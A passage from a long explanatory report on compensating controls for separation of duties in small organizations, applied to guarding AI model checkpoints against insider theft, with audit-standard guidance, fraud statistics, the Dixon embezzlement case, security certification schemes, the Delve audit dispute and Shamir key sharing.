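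Trust also weakens the protection against a stolen account. If Bob approves whatever Alice asks for, an intruder who takes over Alice's account does not need Bob's. Bob could stop this attack with a short call to Alice before approving an unexpected release, but people who work side by side all day may find that awkward or unnecessary.

Pressure on the approver is hard to remove in a small lab. A researcher whose salary depends on the founder may approve a late-night request that they would have questioned from a colleague. A lab could forbid employees to approve their own manager's requests. But in a five-person lab where the founder manages everyone else, nobody inside could approve the founder's requests, so the second person would have to come from outside.

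## What auditors of small organizations accept instead, and whether it works

Auditors often have clients with too few people to separate duties, and must still decide how far to trust the accounts. Perhaps the fullest official advice on this comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its staff wrote *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009) as guidance for auditing smaller companies, with help from auditors who had experience with them.

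### Outsiders and managers as substitutes

The PCAOB staff accept that small companies have less room to separate duties, and they set no minimum number of employees. They tell the auditor to judge whether what the company does instead meets the same objective. Their chapter on the subject describes two substitutes: giving a duty to an outside party and having managers review the work.

An outside party can perform a single check, such as reconciling the bank account each month, or take over a whole function, such as payroll. How the auditor tests the work depends on how much of it they can see. If a consultant works at the company's office and leaves documents behind, the auditor can watch the work and inspect the documents, as they would for an employee. If a payroll firm does everything on its own premises, the auditor may have to follow the separate rules for service organizations, which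 often means relying on a report about that firm's controls, similar to the SOC 2 reports that startups show their customers.

A company that hires an outsider still has to supervise them. When a company uses outside accountants for difficult questions, the PCAOB staff suggest that the auditor consider who oversees the accountants and whether that person knows enough to oversee them. The overseer doesn't have to be able to do the work. If a lab pays an outsider to review its logs, someone at the lab must at least notice when the reviews stop arriving.

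The other substitute is for a manager to review transactions, check reconciliations or count assets from time to time. The auditor asks whether the review is detailed enough to catch the problem in question, whether the manager also has duties that conflict with reviewing, and where the manager's information comes from. In one of the guidance's examples, senior managers look for errors using reports from the accounting software, so the auditor checks that the data in the reports are complete and that the settings for flagging unusual items suit the purpose. Nobody at that company can alter the software's code, which makes its reports easier to trust. The five-person lab lacks that assurance, because its administrator could switch off the recording of downloads, and a colleague who read the log carefully every week could then miss them.

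Reviews also need to leave evidence. Katz (2009), in *PCAOB to Auditors*, summarized another of the guidance's examples, in which a startup's finance department is a finance chief and a clerk. Most of the company's controls are checks the chief makes but doesn't record. The chief leaves after a dispute, the company fires the clerk, and the auditor cannot give any opinion on the controls. A lab that relies on one careful colleague's unrecorded checks could end up in the same position, losing both the checks and any proof of them when that colleague leaves.

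The PCAOB staff add that an auditor cannot conclude that a control works merely because the accounts contained no errors. The auditor has to test the control itself. Similarly, a lab that knows of no leak has little evidence that its log reviews work. It could test them by having someone download a dummy checkpoint without approval and seeing whether the reviewer asks about it.

### From a storeroom to a checkpoint store

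One example in the guidance closely resembles a small lab's situation. A company that sells office furnishings keeps valuable components in a locked storeroom. One employee has access to both the components and their accounting records, so that employee could take a component and adjust the records to match.

The company keeps this arrangement but adds three safeguards. The purchasing manager periodically spot-checks the components on the shelves against both the inventory ledger and the general ledger (the company's main accounts). The company also counts the components at the end of each year. Its computer system prevents the employee from entering transactions or changing the related balances in the general ledger.

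The auditor watches the year-end count and inspects the paperwork for some of the spot-checks. If a check found a discrepancy, the auditor asks about it and examines the records to see whether the company resolved it. The auditor also evaluates the restrictions on the employee's computer access.

Suppose that Alice, in the five-person lab, holds both READ and LOG, and that Bob checks on her. The parts of the example then correspond as follows:

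| Storeroom | Checkpoint store |
|---|---|
| Components | Checkpoints |
| Employee with access to the goods and their records | Alice, with READ and LOG |
| Inventory ledger | The lab's working list of checkpoints and downloads |
| General ledger, which the employee cannot change | An append-only log in an account Alice cannot administer |
| Purchasing manager's spot-checks | Bob's checks, at times Alice cannot predict |
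| Year-end count | A check of every checkpoint, and a search for unlisted copies |

In practice, the lab could work through these steps:

1. Whenever the lab decides to keep a checkpoint, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It writes the hash to both the working list and the append-only log.
2. Every few weeks, Bob picks some checkpoints and compares their current hashes with both records. A missing file or a changed hash means that someone has deleted or altered a checkpoint. The storage system should compute the hashes, so that Bob does not need READ.
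3. Bob compares the downloads in the append-only log with the releases the lab approved.
4. Once or twice a year, the lab checks every checkpoint and looks for copies that are on neither record.
5. Someone other than Alice and Bob takes the auditor's part. This person reads Bob's notes, follows up a few discrepancies, and confirms that Alice still cannot change the append-only log.

Counting works less well for checkpoints than for furniture parts, because copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place with the same hash. The second and fourth steps will therefore reveal deletion and alteration, but not someone copying the file out of the lab. Only the third step can reveal copying, and only if the log records every download. The cloud provider's bill can serve as a rough extra check, because providers commonly charge for data leaving their network and Alice cannot edit the invoice. An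 unexplained charge for 800 gigabytes of outgoing data would be worth investigating.

In the storeroom example, the auditor does not rely on the manager's review alone. The company also denies the employee access to the general ledger, and the manager's comparison depends on that separation. Similarly, if Alice also had ADMIN over the account with the append-only log, Bob would be comparing two records that she controls.

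### What remains of the guidance, and GAO's version

The PCAOB guidance was never binding, because it gives the staff's views, not the board's rules. The PCAOB has since renumbered the standard that the guidance explains, from Auditing Standard No. 5 to AS 2201. The staff might not give the same advice in every detail today.

In the 2025 revision of its rulebook, the Green Book, GAO tells managers to design alternative controls where limited personnel or other factors make separation of duties impractical. It does not list which alternatives are good enough. If a preventive control would be better but managers cannot put it in place, GAO says they should strengthen the detective controls and make them faster. It expects this situation to be rare.

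Fast detection matters a great deal for checkpoints, because a monthly review could find a theft weeks too late to stop it. An automatic alert might give a colleague time to cut the connection, if that colleague is awake and has the power to do so.

The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls*, advice for its own small departments, calls such controls a "last resort" because they usually act after a transaction is complete. The university therefore expects them to go beyond the original requirement. It also describes an inexpensive way to get an outside reviewer, in which two small units swap duties and each reconciles the other's accounts. Two small labs could similarly review each other's download logs. Neither would need access to the other's weights, though the logs can show a competitor what a lab is working on.

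### How often small public companies fall short

Many small companies report ineffective controls even with these substitutes available. US public companies must generally assess their controls over financial reporting each year. According to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, 37.3 percent of non-accelerated filers, which are mostly smaller companies, reported ineffective controls for fiscal 2025, compared with 3.8 percent of the largest companies.

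The 37.3 percent covers every kind of weakness, so the share of small companies reporting poor separation of duties must be lower. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) examined fiscal 2021 reports from companies that assess their own controls without an auditor's opinion, most of them small. Among those that found their controls ineffective, the two most common problems were a shortage of trained accounting staff and inadequate separation of duties. Audit Analytics regards the two as related, since a company with too few accountants has nobody to divide the work among.

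More recent studies report similar findings, though they do not isolate small companies. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) looked at 238 companies of all sizes that had disclosed material weaknesses, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error could get into the published accounts. At least a fifth of those companies had problems in a category that combines poor separation of duties with poorly designed controls, one of the five main themes. Moss Adams' *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025) also lists poor separation of duties as a recurring cause, particularly in smaller organizations.

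Few of these companies seem to solve the problem quickly, and many small ones seem to disclose the weakness and carry on. Ideagen found that 76 percent of the reports of ineffective controls in fiscal 2025 came from companies that had reported ineffective controls before, the highest share in twenty years. Investors can at least consider the disclosure when they value the shares. A private AI lab has no similar duty to tell its investors or customers that one person could take the model.

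### When the boss is the risk

A manager's review can catch a dishonest employee, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest manager. Auditors call it management override when someone in charge uses their authority to get around the controls, for example by telling the bookkeeper to record a sale that never happened. The PCAOB staff consider small companies especially exposed to this, because their senior managers take part in daily work and there are few other managers to notice. In the five-person lab, the founder could ask a researcher to copy the newest checkpoint to a personal drive, and the log would show an ordinary, approved release.

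The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest edition of its *Report to the Nations*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Investigators named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 percent of cases. Owners and executives committed only 16 percent of the frauds, but their median loss was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Their frauds also went undetected longer, for a median of 23 months compared with 8.

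The PCAOB staff tell auditors to look for these safeguards against override: a general commitment to ethics, board oversight, a whistleblower channel, and controls on manual entries in the accounts.

Their example of board oversight is a small utility company. At least once a year, the board's audit committee meets privately to discuss how managers might override the controls and hide it. The committee also asks managers outside finance, such as those in sales and human resources, whether anything worries them. The auditor can attend some of these meetings or read the minutes. If a company has no audit committee, the whole board takes on the role and should include enough independent members. A young lab's board may consist entirely of its founders, and then it provides no check on them. An investor's representative on the board could provide that check by asking each researcher in private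 whether anyone had moved weights outside the normal process.

An auditor assessing a whistleblower channel checks that employees know about it and that the company followed up on the complaints it received. Such channels appear worthwhile, since tips led to the detection of 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's data, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Yet only 24 percent of organizations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85 percent of larger ones. In a lab of five, a hotline that leads to the founder would be useless, and even an anonymous complaint would have only four possible authors. The lab could instead give everyone the contact details of an outside director or lawyer who has agreed to take such calls.

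Manual entries are additions someone makes to the accounts by hand, outside the usual flow of invoices and payments. They give a manager an easy way to change the results. The PCAOB staff suggest restricting who can make them, reviewing them periodically, or requiring two people to authorize each one.

A lab can borrow the distinction between routine and manual actions by letting training jobs keep saving checkpoints without approval, but requiring two people to approve downloading one by hand or changing the log settings. Of the safeguards on the PCAOB staff's list, dual authorization suits checkpoints best because it can stop a copy from leaving the lab. It restrains the founder only if the founder cannot switch it off and the second person feels free to refuse. Even then, as GAO points out, separating duties cannot rule out override, because people can collude.

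### Dixon, Illinois: two decades of failed checks

Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, had an outside accounting firm and elected officials who oversaw its budget, but its comptroller, Rita Crundwell, still stole $53.7 million over two decades. The PCAOB guidance did not cover Dixon because it is not a public company, but the city relied on much the same substitutes.

*Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, describes how Crundwell stole from the city, based on her guilty plea and sentencing documents. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. She called it RSCDA, after a sewer fund that did not exist. She moved money into it from the city's real accounts and spent it on her horse-breeding business, houses and vehicles. She took about $181,000 in 1991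 and $5.8 million in 2008.

Crundwell had all four of the duties that accountants try to separate, at least in practice:

- **Custody:** she could move money between the city's accounts and write checks on them.
- **Authorizing:** she made the transfers apparently without needing anyone else's approval.
- **Recording:** she created 159 false invoices from the State of Illinois to explain the payments to auditors.
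- **Reconciliation:** she collected the city's mail, including the secret account's bank statements, so nobody else could compare them with the books.

On September 8, 2009, she used most of these powers. She wrote two checks on city accounts, for $150,000 and $200,000, and deposited both in the city's capital development fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 check from that fund, made out to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. A false invoice described the payment as the cost of a state sewer project. She then moved $225,000 to her horse business to cover a check for a horse.

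The officials who should have supervised her depended on her for information. She attended budget meetings and blamed the city's lack of money on the economy and on late payments from the state. The mayor did not know that the account existed. CPA Practice Advisor (2013) quoted the mayor as saying there had been a high level of trust in her.

The outside accountants did no better. Clifton Gunderson, which later merged into CliftonLarsonAllen, had audited the city since 1988, according to the Star Tribune. The city's finance director told CPA Practice Advisor that the firm also did the city's monthly bookkeeping and payroll, so for a time it was auditing accounts it had helped to keep. *Good question* (Braverman, 2013) recounts that the firm resigned as auditor in 2005 to keep its other work for the city. The city alleged in its lawsuit that the firm kept doing the audit and paid another accountant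 to sign it. The firm said it only compiled the figures for the new auditor.

According to the city's side of the lawsuit, the false invoices lacked the state agency's emblem and proper contact details (Shaw Local, 2013), which the auditors could have noticed. They could also have asked the state whether it had sent the invoices. The PCAOB staff mention a similar step, in which an auditor confirms a loan directly with the lender instead of relying on the company's own controls. But checking with an outside source can also fail. The city's lawyer alleged that when the auditors asked the bank for all of Dixon's accounts, the bank left out the secret one.

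The parties settled, so no court decided who was at fault. According to an Auburn University case study, Dixon received $40 million: $35.15 million from CliftonLarsonAllen, $3.85 million from the bank, and $1 million from another accounting firm. CliftonLarsonAllen's chief executive spoke of "a shared responsibility" for the fraud continuing undetected.

Crundwell was caught after she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave in 2011, on top of her four weeks of paid vacation, and another city employee took over her duties. The employee asked for all of the city's bank statements, noticed the unfamiliar account and told the mayor, who reported it to the authorities that fall. They arrested Crundwell in April 2012, and a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

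Her earlier absences had exposed nothing because she had a relative or a colleague pick up the mail and set hers aside, including the secret account's statements. But in 2011, someone else did her job and asked for the complete records.

Dixon evidently had someone able to do part of Crundwell's work, so the city could have divided her duties long before. A small lab may not have that option, but it can avoid relying on information from the person it is checking. Colleagues who see only the administrator's monthly summary of downloads know no more than Dixon's mayor did. They should have their own read-only access to the log and to the cloud provider's list of storage locations, where they could find any location that only the administrator knows about, the lab's equivalent of the RSCDA account.

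### Surprise checks and mandatory leave

Some organizations deliberately arrange what happened by accident in Dixon. They require employees in sensitive posts to take leave while someone else does their work, or they rotate people between jobs. Others carry out surprise audits, which give a wrongdoer no time to prepare. ACFE compared fraud losses at organizations that had each safeguard when the fraud occurred with losses at those that did not. It treats job rotation and mandatory vacation as one item, so readers cannot tell from its figures which of the two matters more.

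| Safeguard | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |

Small organizations rarely use surprise audits, job rotation or mandatory vacation. Among those with fewer than 100 employees, 16 percent had surprise audits, compared with 52 percent of larger organizations, and 8 percent had job rotation or mandatory vacation, compared with 32 percent. Their median loss of $126,000 was the highest of any size group. The median at organizations with 10,000 or more employees was nearly as high, at $123,000, but a loss of that size does much more damage to a small organization.

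These comparisons are correlations, so the safeguards may not have caused all of the difference. Organizations chose whether to adopt them, and one that does surprise audits is probably careful in other ways too. All 18 measures ACFE studied were associated with lower losses, even employee support programs, where the median loss was 36 percent lower. Such a program may relieve the money troubles that tempt some people to steal, but it seems unlikely to cut losses that much on its own. Organization size does not explain the pattern, because median losses vary much less between small and large organizations than between those with and without surprise audits.

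ACFE's method of collecting cases also limits what the cases can show. It asked each fraud examiner to describe the largest case they had recently investigated, so the survey leaves out organizations that had no fraud and frauds that nobody discovered. Any thefts that mandatory leave deterred would be missing from the figures. The figures could also overstate the benefit of a control. Surprise audits may turn up small thefts that other organizations never notice, which would lower the median loss without saving any money.

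These safeguards work best against a person acting alone, but about half of the cases in the survey for which ACFE had both the loss and the number of perpetrators involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Collusion is probably less common in fraud generally, since examiners were describing their largest cases, but a lab should not assume that every thief works alone.

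Another reason to expect less from these safeguards in an AI lab is that a thief needs to copy a checkpoint only once, and a surprise check the following month cannot bring it back. Stealing money often takes many transactions, so halving the time to detection can save a great deal. A surprise check may still deter someone who expects it, and it can limit the damage from repeated tampering of the kind ByteDance alleged.

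Mandatory leave adds little burden for a small lab, since its researchers take vacations anyway. The lab should suspend the administrator's access for at least a week or two, because an administrator who can still log in can keep hiding things. The stand-in should do the administrator's actual work and get the list of accounts, storage locations and downloads directly from the cloud provider. Read-only access to the records is enough for this check, so the stand-in does not need all of the administrator's permissions. A second colleague can approve any change that cannot wait.

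## Security certificates for startups

A lab that sells to large companies will probably face a security audit long before a financial one, because customers want proof that a supplier is secure before they sign a contract. Four security schemes are relevant. SOC 2 is an examination under the rules of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that work for the US Department of Defense (DoD), and PCI DSS covers companies that handle payment cards. All four call for some separation of duties and none sets a minimum number of staff, but they differ in how they treat companies too small to separate those duties.

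### Where each scheme puts the exception

| Scheme | Exception for small companies | Who decides that a substitute is enough | Evidence | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | In the guidance under criterion CC5.1 | Managers choose it, and the auditor judges whether the company meets the criterion | Documents, settings and interviews; for a Type 2 report, also samples from a whole period | The auditor may qualify the opinion, and customers draw their own conclusions |
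| ISO/IEC 27001 | Not in control 5.3, but in the companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002 | The company, then the certification auditor | Risk assessment, list of chosen controls, records and interviews | The company must correct the fault, and a major one blocks the certificate |
| PCI DSS version 4 | In a note to requirement 6.5.4, plus a general procedure for substitutes | The assessor, or the company if it assesses itself | A worksheet and tests, repeated every year | The company's bank or the card brands may fine it or stop its card payments |
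| CMMC Level 2 | None in requirement AC.L2-3.1.4 | DoD's chief information officer | Documents, interviews and tests against three objectives | The company loses a point and may get 180 days to fix the problem |

AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) contains the SOC 2 rules. These are divided into criteria, which a company has to meet, and "points of focus", which describe what meeting them usually involves. One point of focus under CC5.1 is for managers to separate incompatible duties and, where that is "not practical", develop "alternative control activities". Another criterion, CC6.3, requires a company to consider least privilege and separation of duties whenever it grants or changes access. Nobody has to assess every point of focus, so auditors have a lot of discretion and could reach different conclusions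 about the same lab.

The AICPA revised the SOC 2 points of focus in October 2022. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, stresses that under the revision nobody should be able to approve or test their own changes. But smaller organizations may meet the oversight objectives with a simpler structure under the same guidance, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

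Several other SOC 2 criteria suit checkpoints, and a lab could build its substitutes for separation of duties around them. CC6.7 covers restricting who can move information out of the company, which corresponds to RELEASE. The guidance under CC7.1 includes tools that alert staff when someone changes a critical file, and comparing checkpoint hashes serves the same purpose. The guidance under CC7.2 includes monitoring for unauthorized actions by authorized staff.

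ISO control 5.3 requires companies to segregate conflicting duties and areas of responsibility. ISO/IEC 27002 acknowledges that small organizations can find this difficult, and advises them to apply the principle as far as practicable and consider monitoring, audit trails and management supervision where they cannot. Auditors do not certify companies against that advice. Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* explains that an ISO 27001 audit assesses a company against the standard's main clauses and the controls it has selected in its Statement of Applicability. A company may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. A lab whose main asset is one file that anybody on staff can copy would struggle to justify leaving out 5.3, so it is better off including the control and documenting what it does in place of segregation.

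PCI DSS requirement 6.5.4 separates roles in live systems from roles in development and testing, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Under the attached note, one person in a small team may hold several roles, provided that additional procedures keep that person accountable. For example, a developer who is also an administrator might use a separate account for each role. A small company can therefore satisfy 6.5.4 without asking for an exception.

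If the company cannot manage even that, it can use the PCI DSS compensating-control worksheet. There it records what prevents it from meeting the requirement, what the requirement is for, what risk the gap creates, what it does instead, how someone verified that the substitute works, and how it will keep the substitute working. The constraint must be a genuine technical or business one. The substitute must give a similar level of defense and go beyond what PCI DSS already demands for the same item. Of the four schemes, PCI DSS gives the clearest instructions for documenting a substitute, and a lab that handles no card payments can still copy the format.

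### CMMC: met or not met

CMMC requires companies to separate duties for the same purpose as NIST's AC-5, according to the text reproduced in ND-ISAC's *CMMC Requirement AC.L2-3.1.4*. The official commentary repeats NIST's advice to keep access administration separate from the audit records. According to DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024), some contracts let the company assess itself, while others require an accredited outside assessor.

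The requirement has three objectives, and the company must satisfy all of them. It must define which duties need separating, assign those duties to different people, and give the matching access to different people. The possible findings are "met", "not met" and "not applicable", with no partial credit for a good substitute.

Under the defense contracting rules, one formal way around this is to ask DoD's chief information officer to accept an alternative measure as equally effective. The assessor cannot grant this approval, but scores the requirement as met if the officer gave it before the assessment and nothing relevant has changed. The CMMC regulation also recognizes "enduring exceptions" for cases where full compliance is not feasible, but its examples are equipment such as medical devices and test rigs, so a shortage of staff fits poorly.

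In practice, the requirement may be applied less strictly. Petronella's *CMMC Level 2*, a guide from a consultancy that prepares defense contractors for these assessments, lists common reasons for failing it. These include small teams in which one person has every system privilege, and a lack of compensating controls where separation is infeasible. The second reason suggests that consultants expect compensating controls to receive some credit. Such controls may well help an assessor understand the company's arrangements, but the regulation does not let the assessor accept them in place of separation.

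The strictness matters less than it seems for a lab of five, because the company defines which duties to separate. The lab could keep the list short, with duties such as administering access and administering logs, and give each to a different researcher. An assessor would probably object if the list left out that pair, since the commentary names it. A contractor with one employee cannot split the duties internally and would need an outside firm to hold one of them.

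A company that fails the requirement loses one point out of 110. If it still scores at least 88, and the regulation allows it to postpone closing all its remaining gaps, it gets Conditional status. This status makes the company eligible for contracts, but expires if it doesn't close the gaps within 180 days.

### A sample record for the five-person lab

A record of a compensating control begins with the reason the lab cannot meet the requirement, and "we have only five people" is a poor one. Four people are enough to keep anyone from taking the model alone, even with one of them away. A lack of skills is a more believable reason. Suppose that Alice is the only researcher who can run the storage system. The record might then read as follows:

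| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Different people administer access to checkpoints and control the records of that access (SOC 2 criterion CC6.3). |
| Why the lab cannot meet it | Only Alice knows how to run the storage system and its logging, and she must be able to repair both at night. |
| Risk | Alice, or an intruder using her account, could copy or alter a checkpoint and erase the record. |
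| Substitute | The storage system sends a copy of every log entry to an append-only log in a second cloud account. Carl administers that account, and Alice cannot log in to it. An alert there messages all five researchers if anyone downloads a checkpoint by hand, changes a permission or changes the log settings, or if entries stop for an hour. |
| Who checks, and how often | Every Monday, Carl compares the downloads in the second log with the approved releases. Every three months, Bob downloads a dummy checkpoint without telling Carl, to see whether he asks about it. Each month, the lab's outside accountant confirms that Carl's notes have arrived. |
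| Evidence kept | Carl's dated notes, including his questions and the answers; the alert messages; the results of Bob's tests; and the cloud provider's own list of who can log in to the second account. The accountant keeps copies for two years. |
| Risk that remains | Alice can still copy a checkpoint. The others would probably know within minutes but could not get it back. Alice and Carl together could hide a copy. |
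| Approval and end date | The other four researchers approve the record. It expires on June 30, 2027, by which time Bob will have learned to run the storage system. |

The alert for missing entries would not go off if Alice stopped recording downloads but kept recording everything else. To catch this, the lab could run an automatic job that downloads a tiny test file every hour, and have the alert also go off when the entry for a test download is missing.

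In a Type 2 examination, the SOC 2 auditor would probably ask for Carl's notes from several weeks in the period. If Carl was on vacation for one of those weeks and nobody stood in, the auditor would list it as an exception. The lab should therefore promise only a review schedule it can keep, because a weekly review that always happens gives better protection and better audit evidence than a daily one that Carl abandons after a few months.

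The end date matters because a substitute can easily become permanent. Once Bob can run the storage system, the stated reason no longer holds, and the lab should either separate the duties or find another honest reason. For CMMC, the lab might not need the exception even now. Carl already controls a set of audit records that Alice cannot touch, so the lab could argue that different people administer access and audit.

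### How a clean report can miss the checkpoints

A SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, although startups often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* notes that the opinion covers only the controls in scope and the stated period. The company's managers describe the system and its controls, and the auditor tests against that description.

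SOC 2 is also limited because its criteria measure controls against the company's own objectives. AICPA explains that these objectives relate to the company's commitments to its customers and to how the system must function to meet them. A lab usually promises to protect its customers' data, but it may have promised them nothing about its model weights, which the lab owns and whose loss it would bear itself.

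Suppose the five-person lab sells access to its model over the internet. Its description covers the servers that answer customers' questions and the database that stores their accounts. The lab leaves out the training cluster, where the checkpoints are, because it never handles customer data. The auditor tests everything in the description and finds no problems. The report is accurate even though all five researchers can still copy the model and delete the evidence.

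A lab that wants the examination to cover its weights can add SOC 2's optional confidentiality category, which extends to trade secrets and intellectual property. The lab would have to designate the weights as confidential, include the checkpoint storage in the system description, and list the controls on it, such as the record above. This costs more and creates more chances for an exception, so a lab that only wants to satisfy a customer has little reason to do it. An investor has more reason to ask for it, because the investment depends on the weights.

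When a lab's substitute for separation of duties consists mostly of people checking things regularly, only a Type 2 report provides much evidence that the checks happen. A Type 1 report contains no opinion on whether the controls operated and no description of the auditor's tests. A lab could write the sample record and receive a favorable Type 1 report before Carl had done a single review.

The other schemes may not cover the checkpoints either. A company sets the scope of its own ISO 27001 certificate. PCI DSS covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect their security, and a training cluster rarely does either. CMMC Level 2 protects sensitive government information. DoD's definition of that information excludes anything in a company's own systems that did not come from a government agency and was not created for one, so it would normally exclude weights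 that a lab trained for its own business.

The AICPA is updating SOC 2 with AI in mind. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists model monitoring, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), prompt manipulation and training data management as topics of the proposed points of focus. It does not list theft of weights. Comments close on January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027. A companion proposal would revise the criteria for how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This proposal could matter more for checkpoints, because the description determines what the auditor looks at.

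### Delve and the quality of startup audits

Even a well-chosen scope is worth little if the auditor does not do the work. The best-known dispute over this concerns Delve, a startup founded in 2023 that sells software for completing SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar audits quickly. The main accusations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous post by someone whose employer had been a Delve customer.

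DeepDelver alleges that the software supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and that customers could accept it with a click. Delve also allegedly drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and audit firms then signed them. If so, the same company prepared the evidence and judged it, which an outside audit is supposed to prevent. DeepDelver makes the same argument under the heading of separation of duties.

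According to the post, the employer also had no time to rewrite security policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them as they were. It had bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000. For that price, Delve offered to include ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, the specialist work would have been priced at $30 an hour. DeepDelver writes that there was only an automated scan, not a penetration test.

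Delve denies the accusations. It called the post "misleading" and said it contained "a number of inaccurate claims", The American Bazaar reported. In a fuller reply, covered in AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance, customer deception*, Delve said customers may choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which other compliance platforms also use. It said it provides templates for documenting a company's processes, as its competitors do, and that these are not "pre-filled evidence". According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributed the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates.

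Templates could reasonably explain why different companies' policies read alike. They explain much less if the companies' reports also contain the same risk assessments and test results, because those should depend on what the auditor found. Similar wording alone cannot show who wrote the auditors' conclusions, which is the main question. DeepDelver is anonymous and plainly hostile to Delve, but linked to the leaked reports so that others could compare them.

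The aftermath adds little evidence either way. Inc. reported that the customers Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x were moving to rival platforms, but they might do that just to protect their reputations. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reported that, according to Delve's chief operating officer, the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) recounts that Delve had by then also been accused of reselling another startup's software without credit, so the split may not have been about audits. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* noted that LiteLLM, a Delve customer, had malware in its open-source project, but a thorough SOC 2 examination would not have ruled that out either.

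The AICPA has concerns about the wider market. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not mention Delve, describes audit firms that rely too heavily on outside software and produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures for different clients. Such work is "nonconforming" under the profession's rules. Peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, learned in a May 2026 alert that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see timelines that look unreasonable or other warning signs, they may compare about five examinations led by different partners. A firm that fails may have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review its completed work. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors about contracts that give a software vendor control over scope, timing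 or access to evidence.

Companies pay their own auditors, even for closer inspections. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) argues that many auditors are lenient because the company they audit chose them and can choose someone else next year. Probo sells compliance software, so it gains from doubts about its competitors, but the incentive it describes is real and also applies to ISO certificates. A lenient auditor would attract customers like a five-person lab that wants a report quickly to close a sale.

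Customers and investors can do some checking themselves. According to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), the AICPA has a database where anyone can look up an audit firm's peer review status and the date of its last review. Customers and investors can also reasonably ask the firm for the review itself and about any ties to software vendors. Another check is whether the report covers the lab's unusual safeguards in detail. If the sample record was in scope, a genuine Type 2 report should describe how the auditor tested Carl's Monday reviews and what the auditor found. A report that mentions only a generic "periodic log review" gives little reason to believe that anyone examined the substitute safeguard.

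## Keys divided among a few holders: the Ronin and Multichain losses

Under the sample record, Alice can still copy a checkpoint, and her colleagues find out only afterwards. If the lab encrypts its stored checkpoints and divides the key among several people, she can still copy the file but needs a colleague's help to use it. The key is commonly 32 bytes, even for an 800-gigabyte checkpoint, so it is easy to divide but also easy to copy.

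Cryptocurrency companies have a similar problem, because whoever can sign a transfer can take the money. The companies behind Ronin and Multichain required several keys, or several shares of one key, for each transfer, but thieves or insiders still took more than $700 million from the two systems.

### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses arithmetic instead of locks to solve a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, the scientists would need 462 locks and each would have to carry 252 keys, because every possible group of five must face a lock it cannot open.

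In k-of-n key sharing, each of n people holds one share of a secret. Any k of them can compute the secret, but k − 1 of them learn nothing about it, even if they pool their shares. The method relies on a fact about curves: two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To divide a secret D, someone picks random numbers a₁ to aₖ₋₁ and forms the polynomial

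q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Holder 1 gets q(1), holder 2 gets q(2), and so on. The secret is q(0), which nobody gets. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than both D and n, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.

For 2-of-3 sharing the curve is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5, the prime is 13 and the random slope is 9, so that q(x) = 5 + 9x. The shares are:

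- **Alice:** q(1) = 14, which leaves 1.
- **Bob:** q(2) = 23, which leaves 10.
- **Carl:** q(3) = 32, which leaves 6.

Any two of them can cancel out the slope and recover the secret:

- **Alice and Bob:** 2 × 1 − 10 = −8, which is 5 modulo 13.
- **Bob and Carl:** 3 × 10 − 2 × 6 = 18, which is also 5.
- **Alice and Carl:** 3 × 1 − 6 = −3, which is 10. This is twice the secret, so the secret is 5.

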